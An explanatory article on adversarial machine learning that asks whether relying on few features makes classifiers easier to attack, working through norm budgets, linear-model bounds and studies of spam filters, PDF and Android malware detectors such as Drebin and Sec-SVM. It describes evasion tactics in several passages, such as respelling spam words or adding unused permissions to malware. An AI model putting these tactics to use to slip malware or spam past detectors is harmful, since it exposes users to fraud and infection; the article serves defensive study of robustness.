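# Does relying on fewer features make a model easier to attack?

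## What it means to rely on few features, and what an attack may change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how models fail when someone tries to make them fail. A model turns a list of measured quantities, called input features, into a decision. For example, it may use the pixels of an image to choose a label, or the permissions a phone app requests to classify the app as malicious or safe. Some models use thousands of features and others only a handful. Researchers have long asked whether using fewer features helps or hinders an attacker, and they have found evidence for both answers.

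A spam filter that blocks any message containing "viagra", "cheap" or "winner" is easy to check, because anyone can read the list and work out within a minute which honest emails it would block. It is about as easy to fool. A spammer can hide the first word by writing "vi@gra", a trick spammers were already using by 2005, when *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) described it. If the filter instead weighs evidence from fifty thousand words, nobody can check it by reading, and misspelling three words leaves most of the evidence in place. But many of those fifty thousand words count in a message's favour, and the spammer can paste any of them in at the bottom of the email, so it is not obvious which filter is safer.

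A model with few non-zero weights needs less memory and processing time, and people find its decisions easier to interpret (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017, *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*). If relying on fewer features also makes the model easier to attack, these practical advantages have to be weighed against the loss of security.

### Four things that can be sparse

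Sparsity means that most entries in some list are zero, and the word is of little use until one says which list.

A linear model relies on few features when most of its weights are zero. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it ignores any feature whose weight is zero. More complicated models have no single weight per feature, so researchers instead compute attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a given output. These scores describe only that output, so only a few features may score highly each time even when the model uses many features overall. For example, a spam filter may rely on three words in one email and three different words in the next, and use the full dictionary across all emails.

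A neural network may instead rely on few connections. It passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it. Engineers often prune the connections between units by setting many of the weights to zero. Even with every connection intact, most of the units' outputs, called activations, can be zero on a given input.

Features can also be internal, meaning properties of the input that a network represents inside itself, usually as directions in its activations. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives "is in French" as an example. Only a few of these features are active on an ordinary input. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, and when it does, their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Some designers build models that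 must decide through a few concepts that people have named. Finally, a small subset of a network's components and connections, called a circuit, may be enough to reproduce a behaviour.

A network can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a network reads a hundred thermometers in a building and sounds an alarm when the building is too hot. Ten hidden units each average ten thermometers, and an output unit averages the ten results. The network has 110 connections, where a fully connected network of the same size would have 1,010, so nearly nine in ten are missing. Yet every thermometer still affects the output with a weight of one hundredth, so the input weights are not sparse even though the connections are. The decision also depends on a single internal feature, the mean temperature, which is about as legible as a feature can be. A second network reads only three thermometers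 and feeds them through a thousand hidden units. It has three input features and 4,000 connections, with none missing. Somebody who holds a lighter under its three thermometers controls the alarm completely, whereas heating three thermometers by 100 degrees in the first building raises the mean by only 3 degrees.

For this reason, work on neural networks distinguishes selecting input features from making the network sparse. *EntryPrune* (2024) explains that removing an input feature means setting all the first-layer weights that leave it to zero, whereas a sparse network has zero weights scattered throughout. *LassoNet* (2019) selects features by letting one into the hidden layers only if it also has an active direct connection to the output.

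Redundancy, rather than the number of features alone, protects the hundred-thermometer alarm. Redundancy means that several features carry enough of the same information that the decision survives the loss of some of them. An alarm that sounds only when all hundred thermometers read hot also uses every thermometer, but it has no redundancy against an attacker who wants to silence it, because an ice cube on any one thermometer is enough.

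### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. Suppose a model correctly gives an input $x$ the label $f(x)$, and an attacker changes the input by $\delta$. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$, the size of $\delta$ stays within some limit $\varepsilon$, and the true label stays the same. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces demonstrations on linear spam filters to 2004 and on deep image classifiers to 2013.

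The condition that an attack must leave the true label unchanged is easy to overlook. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) includes it in the definition by adding an oracle, a process that supplies the correct label. The oracle is a human annotator for photographs, and for a suspicious PDF it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and monitors its behavior. A spam email may pass the filter if its sales pitch is deleted, but the attack fails because the email is no longer spam.

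How to measure the size of $\delta$ matters a good deal more than one might expect. Suppose that an input has four features and the attacker changes them by $\delta = (3, 0, -4, 0)$. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the features that changed, which gives 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count as it was.) The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes: $3 + 4 = 7$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, 4. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms are both cases of the formula

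$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and $\ell_\infty$ is its limit as $p$ grows. Two further changes show where the measures disagree.

| Change | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0, -4, 0)$ | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows contain the same total change, but the spread-out version uses much less of an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the difference grows with the number of features. Across 10,000 pixels, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 allows a total change of 1 if the attacker changes a single pixel, and a total change of 100 if the attacker spreads it evenly. Attackers with such budgets therefore tend to change everything a little, which is a dense attack. An $\ell_0$ budget limits how many features may change but not by how much, so the result is a sparse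 attack. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, spreading the change doesn't allow a larger total, and an attacker does well to change the features to which the model is most sensitive.

The realistic attack budget depends on the application. Demontis and colleagues contrast a spammer, who wants to alter as few words as possible, with someone attacking an image classifier, who may prefer to change every pixel slightly. On an image, the dense attack looks like a slight blur and the sparse one like salt-and-pepper noise. Demontis and colleagues class $\ell_1$ attacks as sparse and $\ell_2$ attacks as dense. Recent work such as *USAD* (2026), on detecting adversarial inputs, follows this convention, classing $\ell_0$ attacks as sparse and $\ell_\infty$ attacks as dense.

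For $\ell_1$ the convention describes only a tendency, since a budget of 4 permits both $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much the attacks depend on concentration. They ran three standard $\ell_1$ attacks on six ordinarily trained image classifiers and capped how far each colour value of each pixel could move. With caps of at most 32/255 of the full range, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the total budget was 4, enough to push four values from one end of the range to the other. Under a cap of 32/255, the attacker has to change at least 32 of the 3,072 values to use the whole budget. So the capped attacks could still be fairly sparse, but they did not need a few enormous changes.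 Results varied more for classifiers trained against attacks.

The sparsity of a change is a matter of degree, and a count of non-zero entries gives a barely visible change the same weight as a drastic one. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, prefer graded measures. One is the Hoyer measure, which compares the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms and ranges from 0, when all entries have equal size, to 1, when only one is non-zero. The changes in the table score 0.6, 1 and 0.

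Text adds a complication because the attacker may edit different units of text from those the model uses as features. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six deep-learning filters by editing characters, words and sentences and by using AI-generated paragraphs. A sender can keep a filter from recognizing a word by altering one character, or change dozens of word features with almost no effort by pasting in a paragraph.

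### What the attacker can reach

A budget limits how much an attacker may change, but it does not specify where the attacker can intervene (the attack surface) or what the attacker knows.

The weakest attacker can only submit inputs and may or may not see the verdict, which NIST calls a black-box attack. Lowd and Meek measured how much seeing the verdict helps against two kinds of statistical spam filter trained on Hotmail messages. An attacker who could only guess at innocent-looking words, using public collections of text, got half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. One who could send test messages and see which ones passed needed 30 words to do the same. These attacks worked even though each filter used just under 290,000 features.

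A stronger attacker can also read the model's parameters. In this white-box attack, the attacker still changes only the input but can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each feature moves the output. NIST studies this case because it approximates the worst case. An attack is adaptive if its designer also knows which defence the model uses and plans around it. Reading the parameters of a three-word filter adds little, since a few dozen test messages might well reveal the list. Reading those of a large network can help considerably, though attackers without access can partly make up for it by training their own model, attacking that, and trying the results on the target.

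The third kind of access is to the model itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a language model's input from tampering, in which the attacker alters the model's weights or activations. Tampering is a realistic threat when a developer has published the weights, someone has leaked them, or customers can train the model further. It also changes which kind of sparsity matters. An intruder who can write to the activations of the hundred-thermometer alarm doesn't need a lighter, because overwriting one number, the mean, is enough.

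### Training against attacks and measuring the result

The best-known defence is adversarial training. The developer repeatedly alters the training examples so that the current model fails on them, then trains it on the altered versions with their correct labels. According to NIST, the resulting models resist attacks better but usually lose some accuracy on unaltered data. It also says that constantly generating new attacks during training takes a lot of computation.

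Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. If the attack is weak, this figure overstates the model's robustness, which has happened often. NIST reports that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another group used adaptive attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences.

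Certified robustness removes that dependence by proving that no attack within the budget, known or unknown, changes the prediction on a given input. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction, which yields a guarantee against $\ell_2$ attacks. Another, formal verification, analyzes the network's arithmetic directly, but is hard to apply to large networks. A certificate covers only the budget it was computed for, so a guarantee against small dense changes to an image may offer very little protection against an attacker who repaints five pixels.

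### Two hunches

One hunch is that a model that relies on fewer features is harder to attack. If a model uses a feature that has no bearing on the true label, an attacker can change that feature freely without changing the label the oracle assigns. Wang and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, a single unnecessary feature can stop a classifier from being robust, however good its other features are. There is also some experimental support. *Less is More* (Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues, 2021) found a subset of the internal features in a network's second-to-last layer that narrowed the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy when classification used only that subset.

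The other hunch is that a model with fewer features has nothing to fall back on if it loses one. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, argued that no single feature should carry too much weight, however informative it looks in training, because it may be missing later. A camera's pixels can die, for example, and a keyword such as "hurricane" can disappear from spam. In a small simulation, they gave one of twenty features a far larger true weight than the rest and then deleted it from some of the test data. The error of a standard linear classifier rose with the chance of deletion, while that of a classifier they had trained for the worst possible deletion stayed roughly flat. An attacker who can choose what to delete is a greater threat than random failure. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, report that shrinking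 a spam filter's dictionary can preserve its accuracy on ordinary email while reducing the number of words a spammer must change to get through.

The two hunches do not strictly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues have useless features in mind and Globerson and Roweis useful ones. In practice, useful and useless features are hard to tell apart. A procedure that picks features for accuracy on ordinary data will drop an informative feature if another carries the same information, even though that redundancy would have mattered under attack. Zhang and colleagues responded by scoring each candidate set of features on both accuracy and the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade the resulting classifier.

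## Linear models: why the answer depends on the kind of attack

For linear models, both hunches are right, but about different kinds of attack. A linear model classifies an input $x$ by the sign of its score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. This rule is simple enough that we can work out the worst possible attack by hand.

### How far an attack can move the score

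If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the input was. If the attacker can change every feature by up to $e$ (an $\ell_\infty$ budget), the best attack lowers each feature with a positive weight by $e$ and raises each feature with a negative weight by $e$. Each change reduces the score by $e|w_i|$, for a total of $e\|w\|_1$. If instead the absolute changes can total at most $e$ (an $\ell_1$ budget), the best attack changes only the feature with the largest $|w_i|$, because a unit of change in feature $i$ moves the score by $|w_i|$. This reduces the score by $e\|w\|_\infty$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $e$, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight and reduces the score by $e\|w\|_2$.

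All three are cases of one rule. The dual norm of $w$ is the largest effect that a change of size 1 can have on the score, so a change of size $e$ can have at most $e$ times that effect:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta, \qquad |w \cdot \delta| \le e\,\|w\|_* \ \text{ whenever } \|\delta\| \le e.$$

The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are dual to each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. In general, Hölder's inequality pairs $\ell_p$ with $\ell_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give the input change that reaches the limit for each norm. They also point out that the fast gradient sign method, a popular attack on neural networks, treats the network as if it were linear and then applies the change for $\ell_\infty$.

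Call the distance of the score from zero, on the correct side, the margin. The smallest attack that can bring the score to zero has size

$$e^{\text{min}} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\|w\|_*}.$$

For a given margin, a linear model is harder to attack with slight changes to every feature if the sum of its absolute weights is small, and with big changes to a few features if its largest absolute weight is small.

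### One strong feature or a hundred weak ones

In this example, an input has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with value 0.1 each. Every feature can range from −1 to 1, and the correct decision is positive. Model A gives the strong feature weight 1 and each weak feature weight 0. Model B does the reverse. Neither model has a constant term.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
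| Score | 1 | 10 |
| Sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | 1 | 100 |
| Length of the weight vector ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 10 |
| Largest weight ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform shift that brings the score to zero | 1 | 0.1 |
| $\ell_2$ change that brings the score to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Total change ($\ell_1$) that brings the score to zero | 1 | 10 |
| Features an attacker must change to flip the decision | 1 | 10 |

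An attacker can turn A's score from 1 to −1 by changing only the strong feature, from 1 to −1. Against B, the attacker has to change ten weak features, because each can fall by at most 1.1, from 0.1 to −1. Nine such changes leave a score of 0.1, and the tenth makes it −1. But a uniform shift of just over 0.1 is enough to change B's decision, whereas A withstands any uniform shift below 1. The two models tie under $\ell_2$ only because of the feature values chosen here. If the weak features had the value 0.2, B would be harder to attack under $\ell_2$, as it already is when the attacker can change only a few features.

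Both models have a largest weight of 1, so B's advantage against sparse attacks comes from its larger margin. Dividing all of B's weights by ten would lower its score to 1 and its largest weight to 0.1 without changing any of its decisions. Comparing weights across models is therefore informative only when their scores are on the same scale.

Models that use both the strong and the weak features fall in between. A model with weight 5 on the strong feature and 1 on each weak one scores 15. An attacker can flip its prediction by changing six features (the strong one and five weak ones) or by shifting every feature by a little over 0.14.

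Adding weak features to a model like B can make it more vulnerable to a small shift in every feature, even as its error on clean data falls. In an example from Ribeiro and Schön, each of $m$ features carries a faint, noisy copy of the quantity to be predicted, and the best predictor puts weight $1/\sqrt{m}$ on every one. As $m$ grows, its mean squared error on clean data, $1/m$, shrinks towards zero, while the sum of its weights, $\sqrt{m}$, grows without limit. With 10,000 features, the clean error is 0.0001, but shifting every feature by 0.01, about the typical size of a feature's value, moves the prediction by a full unit. Adding features also shrinks the largest weight, to 0.01 in this case, so an attacker who can change only one feature by a fixed amount has less effect. The $\ell_2$ length of the weights stays at 1 for any $m$.

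### Attackers who may change a few features by any amount

The formula above does not cover $\ell_0$ budgets, because $\ell_0$ is not a norm and so has no dual. If features can take any value, an attacker can change an ordinary linear model's prediction by making a single feature with a non-zero weight extreme enough. Any protection therefore comes from limits on feature values.

Suppose feature $i$ can move by at most $r_i$ in the harmful direction. Changing it lowers the score by up to $r_i|w_i|$, so an attacker who may change $k$ features picks those with the $k$ largest products. If every feature can move by the same amount $r$, the attacker can lower the score by $r$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights. This sum is a norm and, as *A Note on the Hausdorff Distance between Norm Balls* (2022) sets out, it equals the largest absolute weight when $k = 1$ and the full $\ell_1$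 norm when $k$ covers every feature. The benefit of spreading weight evenly therefore shrinks as $k$ grows.

Its dual is the larger of $\|\delta\|_1/k$ and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ (*Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning*, 2017). This means that changing $k$ features by up to $r$ each can do exactly as much damage to a linear score as changing any number of features by up to $r$ each, with a total change of at most $kr$. So $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ attacks are more alike once the change to each feature is limited. *Mind the box* (2021) points out that the most damaging $\ell_1$ step on an image usually changes several pixels, because a pixel cannot go beyond black or white. Without that limit, the derivation would put the whole change on one pixel. In Model B, likewise, an attacker cannot fit a total change of 10 into a feature that has only 1.1 of room.

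A defender can also change how the model adds up the evidence. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) proposes a truncated score, which multiplies features by weights but drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest products before summing. Applied to model B with $k = 49$, this leaves two products out of a hundred. If an attacker corrupts 49 features, both remaining products still equal 0.1 and the decision stands. That is more than five times as many changed features as plain B withstands, and it works even without limits on feature values. Model A gains nothing, because it has only one informative product.

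The example is a favorable case, because real features conflict even without an attack. For a more general noise model, *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that truncation sacrifices almost no accuracy as the number of features grows, provided the attacker changes no more than about the square root of that number (around 100 features out of 10,000). Redundancy therefore helps a model that discards outliers more than one that only adds up its features. It still doesn't help B against a uniform shift, which leaves no outliers to discard.

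### What a penalty on the weights protects against

Developers usually train a model to make few errors while keeping its weights small, by adding a penalty such as $c\|w\|_1$ to the training loss. This is called regularization, and it is usually meant to stop the model from fitting quirks of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for one common family of linear classifiers, regularization is exactly equivalent to training the model against worst-case changes to its inputs.

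A support vector machine (SVM) is trained on the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Xu and colleagues considered an adversary who can move the training examples by a combined total of at most $c$, and a learner who wants the lowest loss after the adversary's worst move. They showed that the learner's problem is the same as minimizing the ordinary hinge loss plus $c$ times the dual norm of $w$.

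The proof assumes that no linear rule classifies all the training examples correctly. So whatever weights the learner picks, at least one example is misclassified, and any further fall in its score raises the loss by the same amount. The adversary can use the whole budget on that example and raise the loss by $c\|w\|_*$. Splitting the budget across examples does no better, because no example's loss can rise faster than its score falls.

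Choosing a penalty therefore means assuming a kind of attack. An $\ell_1$ penalty helps protect against small changes to every feature, an $\ell_2$ penalty against $\ell_2$ changes, and an $\ell_\infty$ penalty, which depends only on the largest weight, against changes concentrated in a few features. Under an $\ell_1$ penalty, each unit of weight adds the same amount, so a feature gets zero weight unless using it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Under an $\ell_\infty$ penalty, any weight below the maximum can grow without increasing the penalty, and weights tend to end up equal. So preparing a model for attacks that change every feature tends to make it sparse, while preparing it for attacks on a few features tends to even out its weights.

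The shared budget is an odd feature of the theorem, because a real spammer alters every message. Letting each of $m$ examples move by $c$ would allow a total change of $mc$, and Xu and colleagues considered the resulting penalty far too cautious for ordinary noise. Adversarial training does give each example its own budget, and the link to penalties largely survives. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed that the worst-case squared error on an example with target $y$ is

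$$\big(|y - w \cdot x| + e\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

They trained such models on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave sparse weights almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, the standard regression method with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, have since placed adversarial training and a close relative of the lasso at opposite ends of a single family. In adversarial training, every example has the same fixed attack budget, while at the other end the attacker can shift budget between examples.

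A linear model prepared for one kind of attack can be vulnerable to another. Ribeiro and colleagues studied models that fit the training data perfectly with the smallest possible $\ell_2$ norm of the weights. Their upper bound on the damage from $\ell_\infty$ attacks grows with the square root of the number of features.

The paper containing this theorem also makes a claim about SVMs that first map their inputs into another space. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) gave a counterexample to that claim in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. The equivalence described here is unaffected, because the plain linear case involves no such mapping.

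### Tests on spam, PDF files and digits

Demontis and colleagues took this theory to security data. They trained linear SVMs with five different penalties and attacked them on three tasks: spam from the TREC 2007 collection (200 word features), malicious PDF files (114 keyword features) and handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two of the penalties are mixtures. The elastic net combines $\ell_1$ with squared $\ell_2$. The octagonal regularizer, which they proposed, is

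$$\|w\|_{\text{8gon}} = (1-\rho)\|w\|_1 + \rho\|w\|_\infty, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

A low $\rho$ favours zero weights and a high $\rho$ favours equal weights. The penalty is meant to preserve some of a sparse model's efficiency while keeping any single weight from growing too large. It is named for the eight-sided shape it traces out for two weights.

They also measured how evenly each classifier spread its weight over its $d$ features:

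$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}.$$

This is $1/d$ when only one feature has a nonzero weight and 1 when all weights have the same size. Over the 101 features of the earlier example, it is about 0.01 for A and about 0.99 for B.

For spam and PDFs, each run used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half for training and half for testing. The attacker altered the malicious test samples under an increasing limit on how many words or keywords could be changed, and the results are averages over five runs. All the attacks on these two tasks were sparse. *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018) also reports the trained classifiers' properties and their scores on one digit, a 9 that the attacker tried to pass off as an 8. A negative score means that the attack succeeded.

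| Penalty | PDF: zero weights / evenness | Spam: zero weights / evenness | Digit after sparse attack | Digit after dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ($\ell_2$) | 0% / 47% | 0% / 37% | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Infinity-norm | 0% / 100% | 4% / 96% | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| 1-norm | 91% / 2% | 86% / 4% | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic-net | 55% / 13% | 67% / 6% | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 69% / 29% | 12% / 88% | 0.032 | −0.11 |

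The infinity-norm SVM lost accuracy most slowly on spam and PDFs as the sparse attacks grew, as the theory predicts. In the test on a single digit, the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs withstood the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs withstood the dense one. The 1-norm SVM, by far the sparsest overall, withstood neither attack. One digit is weak evidence, though the results fit the derivation.

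The octagonal SVM was a real compromise on the PDFs, where 69% of its weights were zero and it was still reasonably robust to attack. On spam, only 12% of its weights were zero, partly because Demontis and colleagues treated evenness as twice as important as sparsity when choosing the settings for spam.

These tests also left out $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which the 1-norm SVM should handle best because $\ell_1$ is the matching penalty for them. The dense attacks tested had an $\ell_2$ budget, for which the matching penalty is $\ell_2$. The experiments are therefore good evidence that concentrated weights are a liability against sparse attacks, but much weaker evidence about whether sparsity helps against dense ones.

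Evenness did not reliably indicate security on the PDFs. The octagonal SVM resisted the attack better than the standard SVM, even though its evenness was 29% and the standard SVM's was 47%. Demontis attributes this to the fact that the attacker could only add keywords to a file, while the evenness measure assumes that any weight can be attacked in either direction. Adding a keyword that makes a file look more malicious doesn't help the attacker, however heavy its weight.

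Suppose one detector counts four keywords with weights $(4, 0, -1, -1)$ and another uses weights $(2, 2, -2, -2)$. Their evenness is 0.375 and 1, respectively. A malicious file containing each of the first two keywords once scores 4 on both. An attacker who can only insert keywords needs five insertions to push the first detector's score below zero, but only three for the second. The less even detector is safer against this attacker because most of its weight is on a keyword the attacker cannot remove.

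### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the smallest attack compares dual norms at a fixed margin, but changing the penalty also changes the margins. Depending on the data, an $\ell_1$ penalty that throws away fifty useful features may lower the margin by more than it lowers the sum of the weights. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) compares upper bounds on how much worse a classifier might do on new, attacked inputs than on its training data. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, limiting the $\ell_1$ norm gives a far better bound than limiting the $\ell_2$ norm if the true rule uses few features and the inputs are dense. Limiting the $\ell_2$ norm is better if the true rule uses many features and each input has only a few non-zero values. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, found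 that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the attacks grow.

The standard norms also treat every feature as equally easy to change. If feature $i$ can move by up to $d_i$, the damage from moving everything is $\sum_i d_i|w_i|$. If the attacker instead has a limit on total change, with each feature's change measured as a fraction of $d_i$, the best target is the feature with the largest $d_i|w_i|$. *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (2016) works out these weighted versions, which can reverse the comparison between the two models above. If nobody can forge the strong feature, no attack on the input defeats model A, and moving weight to weak features that can be forged only makes the model easier to attack. Designers of Android malware detectors face this problem because some features are much harder to remove from a working app than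 others. Developers also make an assumption about how far features can move when they rescale them to vary by similar amounts, as is common. Xu and colleagues observe that this amounts to expecting larger disturbances in the features that originally varied more.

Finally, the score must be linear. In a neural network, the gradient replaces $w$, but it describes the network only near one input and changes as the attacker moves away. For networks, the linear result is therefore a prediction that has to be tested. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether training image classifiers against $\ell_\infty$ attacks makes their gradients sparser. An exact guarantee is still possible when the last stage is linear and the stage before it is a fixed linear projection. For this case, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural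 Network Classifiers* (Steunou, 2025) derives certificates that grow as the dual norm shrinks.

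## Detectors built on a few telling features: spam, malware and short rule lists

The case against relying on a few features is strongest for spam filters and malware detectors, because attackers change only a few discrete features. A spammer rewrites some words, and a malware author requests an extra permission or adds code that never runs. Spreading weight evenly works worst against attacks that shift every feature slightly, but those attacks aren't possible when each feature is either present or absent.

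### Deleted and substituted words

Globerson and Roweis wanted a classifier that could survive the loss of its best evidence. If the correct label $y$ is 1 or −1, feature $i$ contributes $y w_i x_i$ towards the right answer, and an adversary who can delete $K$ features will pick the $K$ largest contributions. Call their sum $s_K$. The method minimizes the hinge loss on whatever evidence is left:

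$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + s_K\big).$$

Suppose four suspicious words in an email add 5, 1, 1 and 1 to its spam score, for a total of 8. If the spammer deletes the first word, the score falls to 3. If each word added 2 instead, the total would still be 8, but deleting one word would only lower it to 6. Training a model to withstand deletions therefore spreads the evidence across the words in each email, provided the data contain enough redundant words.

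Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature Weighting for Improved Classifier Robustness*, used heuristics to make feature weights more even. One technique of this kind trains many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. A classifier trained without the strongest word relies more on other words that carry the same information, so those words also get some weight in the average.

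Spammers can also replace a feature with an equivalent one, such as a synonym or a respelling. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied this attack and found that reducing the number of features can leave a classifier badly exposed to it. If feature selection has kept "cheap" and dropped "bargain" as redundant, the spammer can write "bargain" instead, which works just as well in the sales pitch but no longer counts as evidence of spam. One remedy is to count interchangeable words as a single feature. This also shortens the feature list, but it keeps the redundancy because the filter still detects any of the words.

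### Drebin and a cap on every weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, attacked Drebin, a detector of Android malware, and then built a more secure version. Drebin inspects an app without running it and records features such as the permissions the app requests, the sensitive system functions its code calls and the network addresses it contains. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and a linear SVM adds up the weights of the features present. The design is old, but Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, found that simple classifiers using this kind of feature still matched a newer deep-learning detector on ordinary apps.

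Demontis and colleagues used data on 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. From over a million features, they kept the 10,000 that best separated the two classes. In the worst case they considered, the attacker knows every weight and works down from the heaviest, adding features that count as innocent and removing ones that count as suspicious. Some features can't be removed because the malware needs them. Malware that reads text messages, for example, needs permission to do so. Adding features is easier, because an app can request permissions it never uses or include functions it never calls.

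The standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after only two changes, with the alarm threshold set so that 1% of harmless apps triggered it. The 10,000 available features gave little protection because a few of them carried so much weight.

The secured version, called Sec-SVM, has the same training objective as the standard SVM but keeps every weight between two limits:

$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}.$$

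This cap has essentially the same effect as the $\ell_\infty$ penalty that suits defending against sparse attacks. Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by testing candidates for ordinary accuracy and resistance to simulated attacks. The largest weight averaged 0.5, against about 2.5 for the standard SVM, so a single change could lower the score by only a fifth as much. The attacker now needed 15 changes to bring detection down to 60%. A third classifier, which averaged 50 SVMs trained on random halves of the features, had a largest weight of about 1 and was less secure than Sec-SVM.

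The cap also changed what the attacker had to do. Against the standard SVM, the attacker most often added a call that retrieves the text of SMS messages. Only 2.4% of malware contained this call, so the classifier had learned to treat it as evidence that an app was benign. Against Sec-SVM, the attacker mostly had to remove features, because the chosen limits allowed more weight on features that suggested malware than on those that suggested a benign app. Removing code from a working app is riskier than adding it, so the number of changes probably understates how much the cap improved security.

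Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the standard SVM when there was no attack. It is also much less sparse. Drebin explains an alarm by listing the features with the heaviest weights, and that list is less informative if hundreds of features are tied at the maximum allowed weight.

Concentrating weight on a few features was a weakness only against edits aimed at the detector. When Demontis and colleagues tested malware that a commercial obfuscation tool had rewritten without regard to Drebin, every classifier still detected at least 90% of it. An attacker who changes enough features can make malware look almost exactly like a harmless app to the detector. The detector then can't tell the two apart however its weights are chosen, and the only remedy is to find features that are harder to fake.

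### Predicting which apps are easy to disguise

Weights describe a detector as a whole, but an attacker starts with a particular app. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether the evenness of an app's attributions (how much each feature contributes to the detector's decision) predicts how well the detector withstands attempts to disguise the app. If it does, a developer can compare detectors without simulating thousands of attacks.

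They used two measures of evenness. For an app with attributions $r$ over $m$ features, let $F(r,k)$ be the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the $k$ largest. The first measure is

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\Big[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(r,k)\Big],$$

which is 0 when only one attribution is non-zero and 1 when all have the same size. The second, $\mathcal{E}_2 = \|r\|_1/(m\,\|r\|_\infty)$, is the evenness measure from the linear experiments, with attributions in place of weights. It depends only on how the largest attribution compares with the average, so it cannot distinguish $(4,4,1,1)$ from $(4,2,2,2)$ and gives 0.625 for both. The first gives 0.6 and 0.8. For an attacker who can remove two features the difference is real, since the top two hold 80% of the total in one case and 60% in the other.

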